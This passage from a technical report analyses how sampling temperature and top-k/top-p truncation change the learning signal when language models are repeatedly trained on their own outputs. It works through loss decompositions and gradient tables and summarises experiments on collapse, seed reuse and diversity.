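Drift cannot explain this second change. On average, drift lowers the chance that two words differ, and with 13,000 words per round, nine rounds of exact resampling would lower it by less than 0.1%. Srivastava observed a much larger change, an increase, in every seed, so it must have a systematic cause. Possible causes in Srivastava's setup include training on each round's text more than once and removing the tokens that mark the end of a text. The loss of rare words fits drift better, because a word expected once in 13,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing. But when Srivastava fine-tuned on human text, the model also used fewer different words and repeated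 the most common one less, yet perplexity improved. Changes in diversity are therefore a poor guide to whether a model has got worse.

Decoding settings have a large effect on the speed of the damage:

- Of the fifteen settings in Srivastava's main grid, temperature 1 without truncation raised perplexity least. At temperature 0.9 it rose to 7.8 times its starting value, and with a top-p of 0.8 to 22 times.
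- *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) let generated text accumulate in the training data of a small recurrent network. The loss on held-out text grew about 90 times faster at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 1, where accumulation was almost harmless.
- Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, found the worst collapse with greedy decoding and beam search, which look for the most likely text instead of sampling. Pure sampling had mixed effects. For SmolLM2, one of their models, it caused the smallest drop in task performance.

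Some rapid collapse comes from a software problem, the reuse of random seeds. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations on text from vLLM. When they gave every request the same seed and reused it each generation, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed at 0.999.

To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number for each entry in the vocabulary and chooses the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. A shared seed gives every request the same numbers, which favor the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more likely, so their lead grows when the next generation reuses the numbers. In the first generation, each text taken alone is still a fair sample from the model. Once the model has trained on text written with those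 numbers, new texts written with them are no longer fair samples even individually, and the average update is no longer zero.

Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published study of model collapse by Kazdan and colleagues. In one iteration of the study's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not re-examine the study's conclusions.

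Using separate seeds did not remove all the damage. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and their perplexity rose by between 33% and about 100% over three generations. The other three became incoherent, although their four-word sequences stayed diverse. These runs are not a clean test of naive self-training because they used a top-p of 0.95, penalties on repeated words and a quality filter.

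### Filtering by text entropy

In an October 2026 experiment, Mitchell tried to slow the loss of diversity without adding human text. In each of six generations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generated 80 documents at temperature 1 and was then trained on 40 of them. Mitchell chose the 40 at random in one version, and in another chose those with the highest entropy rate, estimated from the text alone.

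The estimate measures repetition using, for each word, the length of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. These lengths are greater in more repetitive text. For a document of n words, the estimated entropy rate is n log₂ n divided by the sum of these lengths.

After six generations, the filtered model's text had an entropy rate of 1.43 bits per word, compared with 0.79 for random selection. It also had 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% fewer repeated four-word sequences. A third version, which selected documents by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, did not significantly improve the last three measures. After one round of training, the documents' scores were so similar that the filter could barely rank them.

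The filter did not prevent a drop in accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to about 65% in all three versions. Scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test did not fall significantly in any version.

Mitchell's significance tests compare documents, not training runs. Each version was run only once, so the tests do not measure how much the result would vary between runs, though a repeat with a smaller Llama model gave the same ordering. Forty documents per generation is a very small sample, and the model trained on each set three times, which encourages it to memorise particular phrases.

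The filter works by changing the target distribution. By the previous section's filtering formula, keeping the top half of the documents gives a KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69 nats per document. The filter favors varied phrasing, so the average update makes repetition less likely.

### How far this contradicts the fixed-point claim

The drift results are consistent with the claim that naive self-training is a fixed point, because the average update is still zero. They show that when the samples always come from the current model, nothing returns it to its earlier state after random updates change it.

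Experiments could separate drift from systematic error by varying the number of fresh samples per round. In the exact refitting model, ten times as many samples make drift ten times slower. An error caused by the optimiser, the handling of end-of-text tokens or a reused seed would not shrink in the same way. Neither Srivastava nor Liu and Han report such a comparison at temperature 1 without truncation, so it is unknown how much of the damage they saw was drift.

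Apple's recipe avoids most of this problem because it uses only one round of samples, drawn from a frozen model. Sampling noise can still introduce errors during training, but the model is not then trained on new samples that reflect those errors.

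## How cutting off unlikely tokens creates a learning signal

Truncation moves a model off its fixed point even when the temperature is 1. In the running example, top-2 sampling from the original model gives a target of 0.706 for A, 0.294 for B and zero for C and D. The model gives C and D a combined probability of 0.15, so it doesn't match this target, and training on the samples makes C and D less likely.

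### Splitting the loss

The kept mass, M, is the total probability that the model in training gives to the retained support, S. In the example it starts at 0.85. Zhang and colleagues use it to split the loss exactly:

1. For a token in S, p(v) = M · p(v|S), where p(v|S) is the token's share of the kept mass.
2. Taking minus the logarithm gives −log p(v) = −log M − log p(v|S).
3. Every sampled token lies in S, and −log M is the same for all of them, so averaging over the target q gives

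CE(q, p) = −log M + CE(q, p(·|S))

The first term, the support gate, falls as probability moves into S. The second is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's proportions inside S. At the start, the gate is −log 0.85, or 0.163 nats. The second term is 0.606 nats, which equals the target's entropy and is therefore already at its minimum, so at this point the model can reduce the loss only by moving probability into S.

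The two terms add up to about 0.77 nats. Naive self-training has a higher total, 1.033 nats, even though it gives the model nothing to learn. The total is lower with truncation because a truncated target is easier to predict. The 2025 paper *Distillation Scaling Laws* notes the extreme case, in which a model can trivially match a target with only one token left.

*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) derives a more general split for targets that cover the whole vocabulary. One term compares the target's total probability on S with the model's total, M. In naive self-training with a frozen sampler, both totals start at 0.85, so the term starts at zero and would pull M back down if it rose to 0.90. Truncation raises the target's total to 1, so the term becomes −log M, which keeps falling as M rises.

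### The push on each token

The average gradient on a logit is still p(v) − q(v). For a token outside S, q(v) is zero, so the gradient is p(v) and training lowers the logit. For a token inside S, the gradient has two parts:

−(1 − M) p(v|S) + [p(v|S) − q(v)]

The first part comes from the gate and the second from the fit inside S.

| Token | Gate | Fit inside S | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
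| A | −0.106 | 0 | −0.106 |
| B | −0.044 | 0 | −0.044 |
| C | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

At first only the gate acts, because truncation preserves the ratio of A to B, which is 2.4 to 1 in both the model and the target. One update with a step size of 1 on the logits raises the kept mass from 0.85 to 0.871, but it raises A's logit more than B's, and B's probability falls from 0.250 to 0.245. The ratio is now above 2.4 to 1, so the fit inside S favours B, and with enough training the ratio returns to that value.

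The gate disappears if the training software rescales the model's probabilities within S before computing the loss. Such rescaling is common in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that such a loss does not directly raise or lower the probability outside S. Adding the same constant to every retained logit changes M but not the proportions inside S, so the loss stays the same.

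They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way on the top 256 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Over 500 steps, the gap between the student's and the teacher's probability outside S rose from 0.028 to 0.057, while in a run with the full vocabulary it shrank slightly. If a model trained on its own truncated distribution with this loss, every gradient would start at zero, so the model would again be at a fixed point. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the gate because it computes log p(v) over the whole vocabulary.

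### A minimum that training cannot reach

The loss would reach its minimum of 0.606 nats if C and D had probabilities of exactly zero. A softmax with finite logits never outputs zero, so the model can approach this minimum but never reach it. Zhang and colleagues stress that training therefore never stops pushing down the probabilities of tail tokens.

It does weaken, because each outside token's gradient equals its own remaining probability. A case with one token inside S and one outside shows how fast. Let m be the outside token's probability, and let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps:

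1. The gradients on the two logits are −m and m, so the gap between the logits grows at a rate of 2m.
2. When the gap grows by a small amount, m falls by m(1 − m) times that amount.
3. Together these give dm/dt = −2m²(1 − m).
4. For small m, the solution is approximately m = 1/(2t + c), where c depends on the starting point.

The outside probability and the push therefore both fall roughly as 1/t. Starting from 0.15, the outside probability reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 48 and 0.001 at t ≈ 499, so reaching 0.001 takes about ten times as much training as reaching 0.01. This calculation treats the logits as free parameters. In a real network, other small forces such as weight decay can balance the push while some outside probability remains.

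### Why top-p adapts to the context

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that top-p can keep as few as one or two tokens when the model is confident and many when it is uncertain. The table compares top-2 with a top-p threshold of 0.8 in three contexts.

| Probabilities | Gate with top-2 (nats) | Tokens kept by top-p | Gate with top-p (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.003 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.030 |
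| 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.163 | 2 | 0.163 |
| 0.30, 0.26, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.580 | 4 | 0 |

Top-2 creates the strongest learning signal in the last context, where the model has four nearly equal choices. Top-p leaves that context unchanged and removes the whole tail in the first one. Top-p also limits the initial gate loss to at most −log 0.8, or 0.223 nats, because the kept mass starts at or above the threshold of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues base their account of SSD on this difference between contexts with one right next token and contexts with several good ones.

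At most positions, language models put most of their probability on a few tokens. Ghita and Desai measured Qwen3-4B's probabilities at about 905 million positions in reasoning text. Out of a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the top 15 held at least 90% of the probability at 99.0% of positions, and at least 99% at 93.4% of positions. The remaining unlikely tokens, called the tail, still matter in a long response. If each of 100 positions has a 3% chance of producing a tail token, about 95% of responses drawn by plain sampling will contain at least one.

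Some direct evidence suggests that an adaptive cut-off makes a better target than a fixed one. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on a larger teacher's truncated probabilities. Keeping the top 50 tokens at every position gave 5% of the improvement that the teacher's full distribution gave over ordinary training. A top-p threshold of 0.98, capped at 100 tokens, also kept 50 tokens on average but gave 47% of that improvement.

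When each round samples from the newly trained model, top-p can remove more tokens each time. At a threshold of 0.7, the first round in the running example keeps A and B. If the model fits that target exactly, A's probability becomes 0.706, which is enough to meet the threshold without B, so the second round removes B. Top-2 would keep both tokens in every later round. SSD avoids this repeated removal because it has only one round.

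### A signal spread over many samples

SSD's training data contain one sampled token at each position, not the target's full list of probabilities. If that token is A, the update is the same as in naive self-training, and it lowers the logits of B, C and D. You can't tell from this sample that the sampler could never have chosen C.

In naive self-training, one sample in ten is a C on average, and it raises C's logit by as much as the other nine lower it. Truncation prevents C from being sampled, so every sample lowers C's logit.

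A missing tail is hard to notice in a small sample. Without truncation, twenty draws from the example context would contain no C or D about 4% of the time. If the tail held only 1% of the probability, it would take about 300 draws for the absence of tail tokens to be that unusual. Because exact contexts rarely recur, the evidence has to accumulate across similar ones, such as the many places in a program where a variable name must match an earlier one. The network's shared parameters make this possible, but they can also make a truncated token less likely in contexts where it is right.

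### Rare right answers

The main objection to truncation is that it selects tokens by how likely they are, whether or not they are correct. Suppose C, which truncation removes in the example, is the right token. If training raises the total probability of S to 0.99 and leaves the relative probabilities within S and within the remaining tokens unchanged, C's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.007. The chance of producing C at least once in ten attempts then drops from 65% to about 6%.

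Truncation can still help on average if more likely tokens tend to be correct more often. Suppose that, across many contexts like this one, A is right 60% of the time, B 25%, C 10% and D 5%. A model that samples with those same probabilities is right 43.5% of the time. Keeping only A and B raises this to 49.7%, but the model can then never produce the right token in the 15% of contexts that need C or D, so making many attempts helps less.

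Some unlikely tokens, such as "wait" and "however", are useful because they can start a new line of reasoning. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that, even among unlikely tokens, these words had higher average probabilities than irrelevant words. They therefore set a low cut-off, at 2% of the top token's probability, and used the truncated distribution to protect some of the remaining unlikely tokens during training. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 percentage points above earlier methods. In the running example, their cut-off would be 0.012 and would remove nothing. Their result supports mild truncation, but it does not show that truncation is enough on its own, because their training also rewarded correct answers.

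Even when the kept mass is high, the kept tokens can leave out an important one. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a student model to choose between answering directly and calling a tool, such as a search function. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the token that opens a tool call only 0.4% of the time. The loss rescaled the student's probabilities too, so it had no gate, and the student received no direct correction when it overestimated that token. The student made unnecessary calls in 14.2% of cases.

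Shen and colleagues then restored the missing token at every position in the direct-answer examples, which pushed its probability down. Unnecessary calls fell to 3.7%, but the model also made fewer of the necessary calls, 79.1% instead of 91.5%. The gate pushes down every token outside S in a similar way, so it could also make a token rarer in contexts where it is needed.

### Experiments with truncated targets

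Guo, Dennis and colleagues tested truncation at temperature 1 in a setting close to self-training in *When Mean CE Fails* (May 2026). They trained a 34-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, then froze it and used it as the teacher for students of the same size and architecture. The students learned from the teacher's top 5, 15 or 40 tokens, or from its full distribution. They rescaled the teacher's probabilities within the retained set but not the students', so the loss included the gate.

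The table gives each model's loss on real stories, in nats. The median shows the loss on a typical token, and the 95th percentile shows the loss on tokens the model predicted poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
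| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

Stronger truncation made typical tokens easier for the students to predict and rare ones much harder. The share of tokens with a loss above 10 nats was 0.4% for the teacher and 2.9% for the top-5 student. The gate predicts this pattern. In the four-token example, if the original probabilities match real text, raising the total probability of the kept tokens to 0.99 lowers the loss on A from 0.51 to 0.36 nats. The mean loss still rises from 1.03 to 1.31 nats because the cut tokens, C and D, still occur in real text.

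The ratings are weaker evidence of better writing. The top-5 student scored significantly higher than the student trained on the full distribution, but its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error. Each setting had only one training run. The models also wrote their continuations at temperature 0.8 with top-40 sampling, which already removed most of the unlikely tokens.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in losses on educational web text, with 150-million-parameter students and a 355-million-parameter teacher. The top-5 student had a lower median loss than the teacher (2.39 against 2.46 nats) but a much higher mean loss (4.20 against 3.25). In both experiments, the students received contexts from existing text and the teacher's retained probabilities at every position. A model trained with SSD learns from single sampled tokens in responses it generated itself, so its training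 signal is noisier.

Anshumann and colleagues also found that truncation made models overconfident. Their 300-million-parameter students had a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.7% when trained on the teacher's full distribution and 4.7% when trained on its top 12 tokens. The top-12 student also had a worse mean loss than a model trained without a teacher. The same was true of a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the top 12 tokens, with a loss of 2.50 nats against 2.37, yet its average score on a set of standard tasks was slightly higher, 56.6 against 55.6. A model can therefore do better on tasks despite a worse mean loss, although the gain here could come from the teacher's extra information instead of the truncation.

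### When masking makes training diverge

Truncated targets can also break training if the loss weights the logarithms differently. In *Beyond Single Tokens*, Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (March 2026) distilled diffusion language models, which generate many tokens in parallel and refine them over several steps. They wanted students to learn from a teacher with top-p truncation, but training diverged when they used the usual implementation, which replaces the logits of removed tokens with a huge negative number, such as −10²⁰.

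Hoogeboom and colleagues use a loss that multiplies the student's probabilities by the teacher's log-probabilities. If the student gives a removed token a probability of 0.05, that token contributes a term of about 5 × 10¹⁸, and the gradient can explode. They avoided this by lowering the logits of such tokens by 2 instead of removing them, which makes each one about 7.4 times less likely relative to the retained tokens but keeps the loss finite.

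Ordinary fine-tuning on truncated samples does not have this problem. Its loss multiplies each token's target probability by the logarithm of the model's probability, so a removed token, whose target probability is zero, adds nothing to the loss. The gradient on that token's logit is the model's own probability for the token, which cannot exceed 1.

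## How temperature changes the target, alone and with truncation

Sampling at a temperature other than 1 also moves a model off its fixed point, even when the target keeps every token. In the running example, the target at T = 2 is 0.427, 0.276, 0.174 and 0.123, so training makes A less likely and the other three tokens more likely.

### An entropy term and a KL term

Zhang and colleagues split this loss into a term that changes how spread out the model is and a term that ties it to the target. The first term uses Rényi entropy, a family of measures of spread with an adjustable order, α:

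H_α(p) = log[Σ p(v)^α] / (1 − α)

Low orders α give unlikely tokens more weight. The formula becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2, it gives the collision entropy that Srivastava measured in GPT-2's output.

Let p be the model in training, p_T the same model at temperature T, and q the original model at temperature T. Without truncation, the split takes five steps:

1. Let Z = Σ p(u)^(1/T), so that p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Z.
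2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives −log p(v) = −T log p_T(v) − T log Z.
3. Averaging over the target gives CE(q, p) = T · CE(q, p_T) − T log Z.
4. The cross-entropy on the right equals H(q) + KL(q‖p_T).
5. By the definition of Rényi entropy with α = 1/T, −T log Z equals (1 − T) H_{1/T}(p).

The result is

CE(q, p) = (1 − T) H_{1/T}(p) + T · KL(q‖p_T) + T · H(q)

The last term is constant. At the start, p is the original model, so p_T equals q. The KL term is then at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The initial gradient of the loss therefore comes entirely from the entropy term. For T = 2, the entropy's coefficient is −1, so lowering the loss means raising the entropy.

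The gradient with respect to the logit of token v is p(v) − p_T(v) for the entropy term and p_T(v) − q(v) for the KL term. These add up to the usual p(v) − q(v). The table gives both terms' gradients at T = 2, first for the original model and then for a model that has reached the target.

| Token | Entropy term at the start | KL term at the start | Entropy term at the target | KL term at the target |
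|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.173 | 0 | 0.091 | −0.091 |
| B | −0.026 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| C | −0.074 | 0 | −0.040 | 0.040 |
| D | −0.073 | 0 | −0.057 | 0.057 |

On its own, the entropy term would keep flattening the model past the target, but the KL term grows as the model moves away from the original. The two balance exactly when the model equals the original at T = 2.

Below T = 1 the coefficient 1 − T is positive, so training lowers the entropy. At T = 0.5 the first gradients are −0.228, 0.106, 0.077 and 0.044, so gradient descent raises A's logit and lowers the rest. At T = 1 the entropy term is zero, leaving only the term that pulls the model back toward the original.

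### Which tokens gain

The Rényi entropy also sets the threshold that determines which tokens gain probability, exp(−H_{1/T}(p0)). When T is above 1, the target raises the probability of every token that was originally below this threshold. In the example the threshold is 0.304, so even B, the second most likely token, gains a little. When T is below 1, tokens below the threshold lose probability instead. At T = 0.5 the threshold is 0.435, so only A gains.

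Above T = 1, the least likely tokens gain by the largest factor. D's probability grows by a factor of about 2.5, C's by 1.7 and B's by 1.1. The effect is much worse in a real vocabulary, where many unlikely tokens gain at once. Suppose one right token has a probability of 0.97 and a thousand wrong ones share the remaining 0.03 equally. At T = 2, the right token falls to 0.15 and the wrong ones together rise to 0.85. This is why most of the code that Zhang and colleagues sampled at T = 2 without truncation was unusable.

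### Greedy decoding, pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

As T approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the most likely token. vLLM switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001. In the running example, the target is then 1 for A and 0 for the rest. The loss is −log 0.60, or 0.511 nats, and the gradients are −0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Top-1 sampling gives the same target at any temperature.

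Training on this target doesn't change what greedy decoding produces in this context, at least at first. A was already the most likely token, and each update increases its lead, whether A is right or wrong. Someone who samples from the trained model will see more A's, as they would by sampling from the original at a low temperature. Greedy output can change later, because updates in one context also affect others through the shared parameters.

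Experiments with greedy text show roughly this combination. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, nine generations of training on greedy text raised SmolLM2's perplexity on human text from 13.4 to 90.2. Its next-token accuracy fell much less, from 47.9% to 44.0%. Accuracy depends only on which token ranks first, while perplexity also rises when a model is too confident in a wrong token. GPT-2 had worse perplexity after training on greedy text than on plain samples (82.7 against 58.6), but better accuracy (34.9% against 32.5%).

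Training a model on its own best guesses is a much older idea than language models of this kind. In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimisation for classifiers, which adds the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples to the training loss. In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee proposed pseudo-labels, which treat the most likely class as if it were the correct label. Lee argued that the two methods have much the same effect.

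In the four-token example, minimising entropy directly gives logit gradients of −0.313, 0.088, 0.127 and 0.098, with the same signs as those from the greedy target. Unlike the loop in this report, both methods also trained on real labels, which limited how far the model could reinforce its own mistakes. Confidence helps a classifier if the classes form well-separated clusters, because the boundary then moves into the empty space between them. It's less clear that this applies to text, where many contexts have several good continuations.

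*Let the Data Decide* (2026), a study of distillation from a teacher's 256 most likely tokens, also compares low-temperature targets to pseudo-labels. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) applied entropy minimisation to a language model and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Average scores tended to rise with the temperature used to generate the training text, but the best single scores came at a temperature of around 0.5. Results varied so much between runs that the study repeated each setting with 16 random seeds.

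### Temperature and truncation together

With both devices active, the same derivation applies inside the retained support. Zhang and colleagues add the support gate from the previous section and obtain

CE(q, p) = −log M + (1 − T) H_{1/T}(p(·|S)) + T · KL(q‖p_T(·|S)) + T · H(q)

Here p(·|S) is the model's distribution restricted to S and rescaled to sum to 1, and p_T(·|S) is that distribution at temperature T. The gate moves probability into S, the entropy term changes how it is distributed within S, and the KL term limits that change.

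With T = 2 and top-2 sampling, the target for the running example is 0.608 for A and 0.392 for B. The original model is about 0.18 nats away from this target. Truncation accounts for 0.16 nats of the difference, and the changed ratio of A to B accounts for the other 0.02.

| Token | Gate | Entropy term | Total | Total at T = 2 without truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.106 | 0.098 | −0.008 | 0.173 |
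| B | −0.044 | −0.098 | −0.142 | −0.026 |
| C | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | −0.074 |
| D | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.073 |

For A, the gate and the entropy term nearly cancel, so the first update mainly moves probability from C and D to B. High temperature alone would make C and D more likely. With truncation they become less likely, because the entropy term acts only on tokens in S and no longer raises them. If S contains a single token, the entropy term is zero.

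Zhang and colleagues call a context with one right next token and a tail of wrong ones a lock, and a context with several good next tokens a fork. At a lock, S, the set of tokens kept after truncation, is small, and truncation causes most of the change in the target. At a fork, S holds several tokens, and high temperature makes their probabilities more equal. The same settings can therefore sharpen the distribution in one context and flatten it in another.

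This depends on S being small at locks, and top-p alone may not ensure that. Since vLLM applies temperature first, top-p adds up probabilities that are already flattened. In the example with a thousand wrong tokens, a top-p threshold of 0.8 at T = 2 keeps the right token and 765 wrong ones. Setting top-k to 20 first leaves only 19 wrong tokens, and the right token then holds 0.90 of the rescaled probability. Since this exceeds the 0.8 threshold, top-p removes all 19. Temperature never changes which tokens top-k keeps, because it preserves their ranking.

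If the temperature is high enough, truncation can keep unlikely tokens that it would otherwise remove. For the lock with probabilities 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003, and a top-p threshold of 0.8, the first token has probability 0.88 at T = 1.5 and is the only one kept. At T = 2 its probability falls to 0.78, below the threshold, so the second token is also kept, with a target probability of 0.126, up from 0.02. If that token is wrong, training makes the mistake more common.

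### Temperatures multiply

Suppose a model exactly fits a target made at temperature T₁, and someone then samples from it at temperature T₂. Making the target raises each original probability to the power 1/T₁, and sampling raises the result to the power 1/T₂. The combined power is 1/(T₁T₂), so the two temperatures act as a single temperature, T₁T₂.

A model trained at T = 2 and sampled at T = 0.5 therefore reproduces the original distribution. With truncation, the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities return to their original values, but the removed tokens stay at zero. After training with T = 2 and top-2, sampling at T = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.706 and B 0.294, the same as top-2 sampling from the original model at T = 1.

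By the same rule, n rounds of training at temperature T are equivalent to one round at temperature Tⁿ, if each round samples from the model trained in the previous round.

| Rounds | Temperature per round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.427 | 0.276 | 0.174 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.336 | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.253 | 0.246 | 0.241 |
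| 1 | 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Small departures from T = 1 also build up over rounds. Ten rounds at T = 0.9 have the same effect as one round at T = 0.35, and ten at T = 1.1 the same effect as one at T = 2.6. They don't build up with a frozen sampler, because every round has the same target.

### New fixed points

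Every distribution is a fixed point of naive self-training, which samples at temperature 1. At any other temperature T, a distribution is a fixed point only if its probabilities stay the same when raised to the power 1/T and rescaled. This happens only when all the nonzero probabilities are equal, so the distribution must either put all its probability on one token or split it evenly among several. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) similarly proves that when a model has learned the true distribution, decoding by sampling at a temperature other than 1 is optimal only if that distribution is uniform or puts all its probability on one outcome.

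The temperature determines which of these the loop approaches. Each round multiplies the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities by 1/T. Above T = 1 the differences shrink and the model approaches equal probabilities on its support, while below T = 1 they grow and it approaches its most likely token, unless there is an exact tie for most likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which studies temperature applied to whole sequences, shows that the low-temperature limit splits probability evenly among the tied sequences. In a real loop, sampling noise would soon break such a tie.

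Truncation at T = 1 has a different set of fixed points. Top-k leaves any distribution over k or fewer tokens unchanged, so it has no further effect after the first round. With a top-p threshold of 0.8, a distribution stays unchanged only if each of its tokens has a probability above 0.2, so it can have at most four tokens.

When temperature and truncation act together, a fixed point has to satisfy both conditions. With T = 1.5, a top-k of 20 and a top-p threshold of 0.8, the only fixed points are even splits among one to four tokens. The running example would end with A, B and C at a third each. The lock that starts at 0.97 would end with a single token at probability 1.

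As described earlier, keeping old samples in the training data prevents most of the loss of diversity from random drift, but it does not prevent the changes caused by sampling at a temperature other than 1. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) analyse a model that adds each new sample to its data and retrains on everything. They prove that the model still degenerates, either to a uniform distribution over a set of outputs or to a few outputs, unless enough outside data keeps arriving.

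Accumulation makes the process slow, because adding one sample to a dataset of k samples changes its frequencies by only about 1/k. Near a uniform distribution at T = 2, the remaining differences between tokens shrink roughly as 1/√k, so the dataset must grow a hundredfold to reduce them tenfold.

### Experiments with several rounds

The strongest sign of this build-up comes from runs at T = 0.9 in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. By the ninth generation, these should be equivalent to a single round at T = 0.39. A diversity score based on the share of unrepeated word sequences fell from 87.8 to 25.1 for GPT-2 and from 83.0 to 24.4 for SmolLM2. With plain sampling, it rose slightly for both models. Each generation started from the same pretrained model but trained on the previous generation's text, so the temperatures could still multiply.

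The results for truncation are less clear. In SmolLM2, diversity fell further with a top-p of 0.95 (from 87.4 to 47.4) than with a top-k of 50 (from 82.6 to 57.4), which fits the idea that only top-p keeps removing tokens. But in GPT-2, diversity fell further with top-k (from 84.6 to 70.2) than with top-p (from 92.3 to 86.7).

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* separates the sharpening caused by truncation from the sharpening caused by training on the same samples twice. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95, and then trained on its answers for two passes. The entropy of its next-token predictions on those answers fell from 0.293 nats in the first round to 0.117 in the fifth. Turning off top-p slowed the fall, and training for a single pass slowed it more. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat, starting at 0.292 nats and ending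 at 0.296. This setup is close to naive self-training, so the result supports the zero-gradient argument over several rounds, although it comes from a single run.

The effect of top-p grew in the standard version. When the top token already has a probability of 0.95 or more, a threshold of 0.95 removes every other token. This was true of 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds.

Most of the change in that experiment was in confidence. On 600 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. A single temperature per round, chosen without using the correct answers, restored the match between confidence and accuracy about as well as a temperature fitted to those answers. The model's ranking of its answers by confidence got somewhat worse, since accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

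*SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop with the settings worked through above: T = 1.5, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. For five rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model wrote 16 answers to each of 291 simple Python problems and trained on all of them. A comparison loop used "standard sampling", the paper's term. The table gives results on 500 other problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and the last column counts structurally different correct programs per problem among 16 attempts.

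| Loop | Pass@1 after five rounds | Change in pass@1 | Pass@16 after five rounds | Different correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD settings | 35.96% | −1.85 points | 65.6% | 3.71 |
| Standard sampling | 41.30% | +3.38 points | 66.0% | 3.09 |

Before training, the model in the standard-sampling loop produced 4.02 different correct programs per problem. The SSD loop kept more of this variety than the standard-sampling loop but was less reliable on a single attempt. Flatter distributions at forks would have this effect, since the model samples its most likely continuation less often. The gain from standard sampling is harder to explain, because naive self-training should produce no change on average. Long and colleagues also trained on the prompts and weighted each response equally regardless of length, and both choices can shift the average update. They ran each loop only once.

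### Restoring exploration before reinforcement learning

A model can also learn its own tempered distribution directly, without sampling at a different temperature. *Internalize the Temperature* does this to correct a side effect of reinforcement learning, which often narrows a model to so few answers that it stops finding better ones.

At each step, the current model generates responses at temperature 1. The method computes the model's full next-token probabilities at T = 1.2 and uses them as the target. In the version with the best results, the gradient on each logit is p(v) − p_T(v), which is the entropy term from the start of this section. The method recomputes the target from the current model at every step, so the KL term never builds up to oppose the entropy term. The gradient of the reverse-KL version mentioned earlier points in the direction that raises ordinary entropy fastest.

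The method therefore has to stop early. On two Qwen base models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, the method took 6 and 15 steps to raise entropy from below 0.08 nats to above 0.12. In a longer run on the larger model, entropy began to rise faster after about 16 steps and reached 2.5 nats by step 31. On a model without prior reinforcement learning, entropy rose from 0.8 to more than 7 nats in 17 steps. A uniform distribution over Qwen's vocabulary has the maximum entropy, 11.9 nats, so this model's entropy was already more than half the maximum.

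After the short treatment, reinforcement learning resumed. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts per problem on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Sampling at T = 1.2 during reinforcement learning | Learning the T = 1.2 distribution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.40% | 30.86% | 31.46% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.27% | 35.93% | 36.60% |

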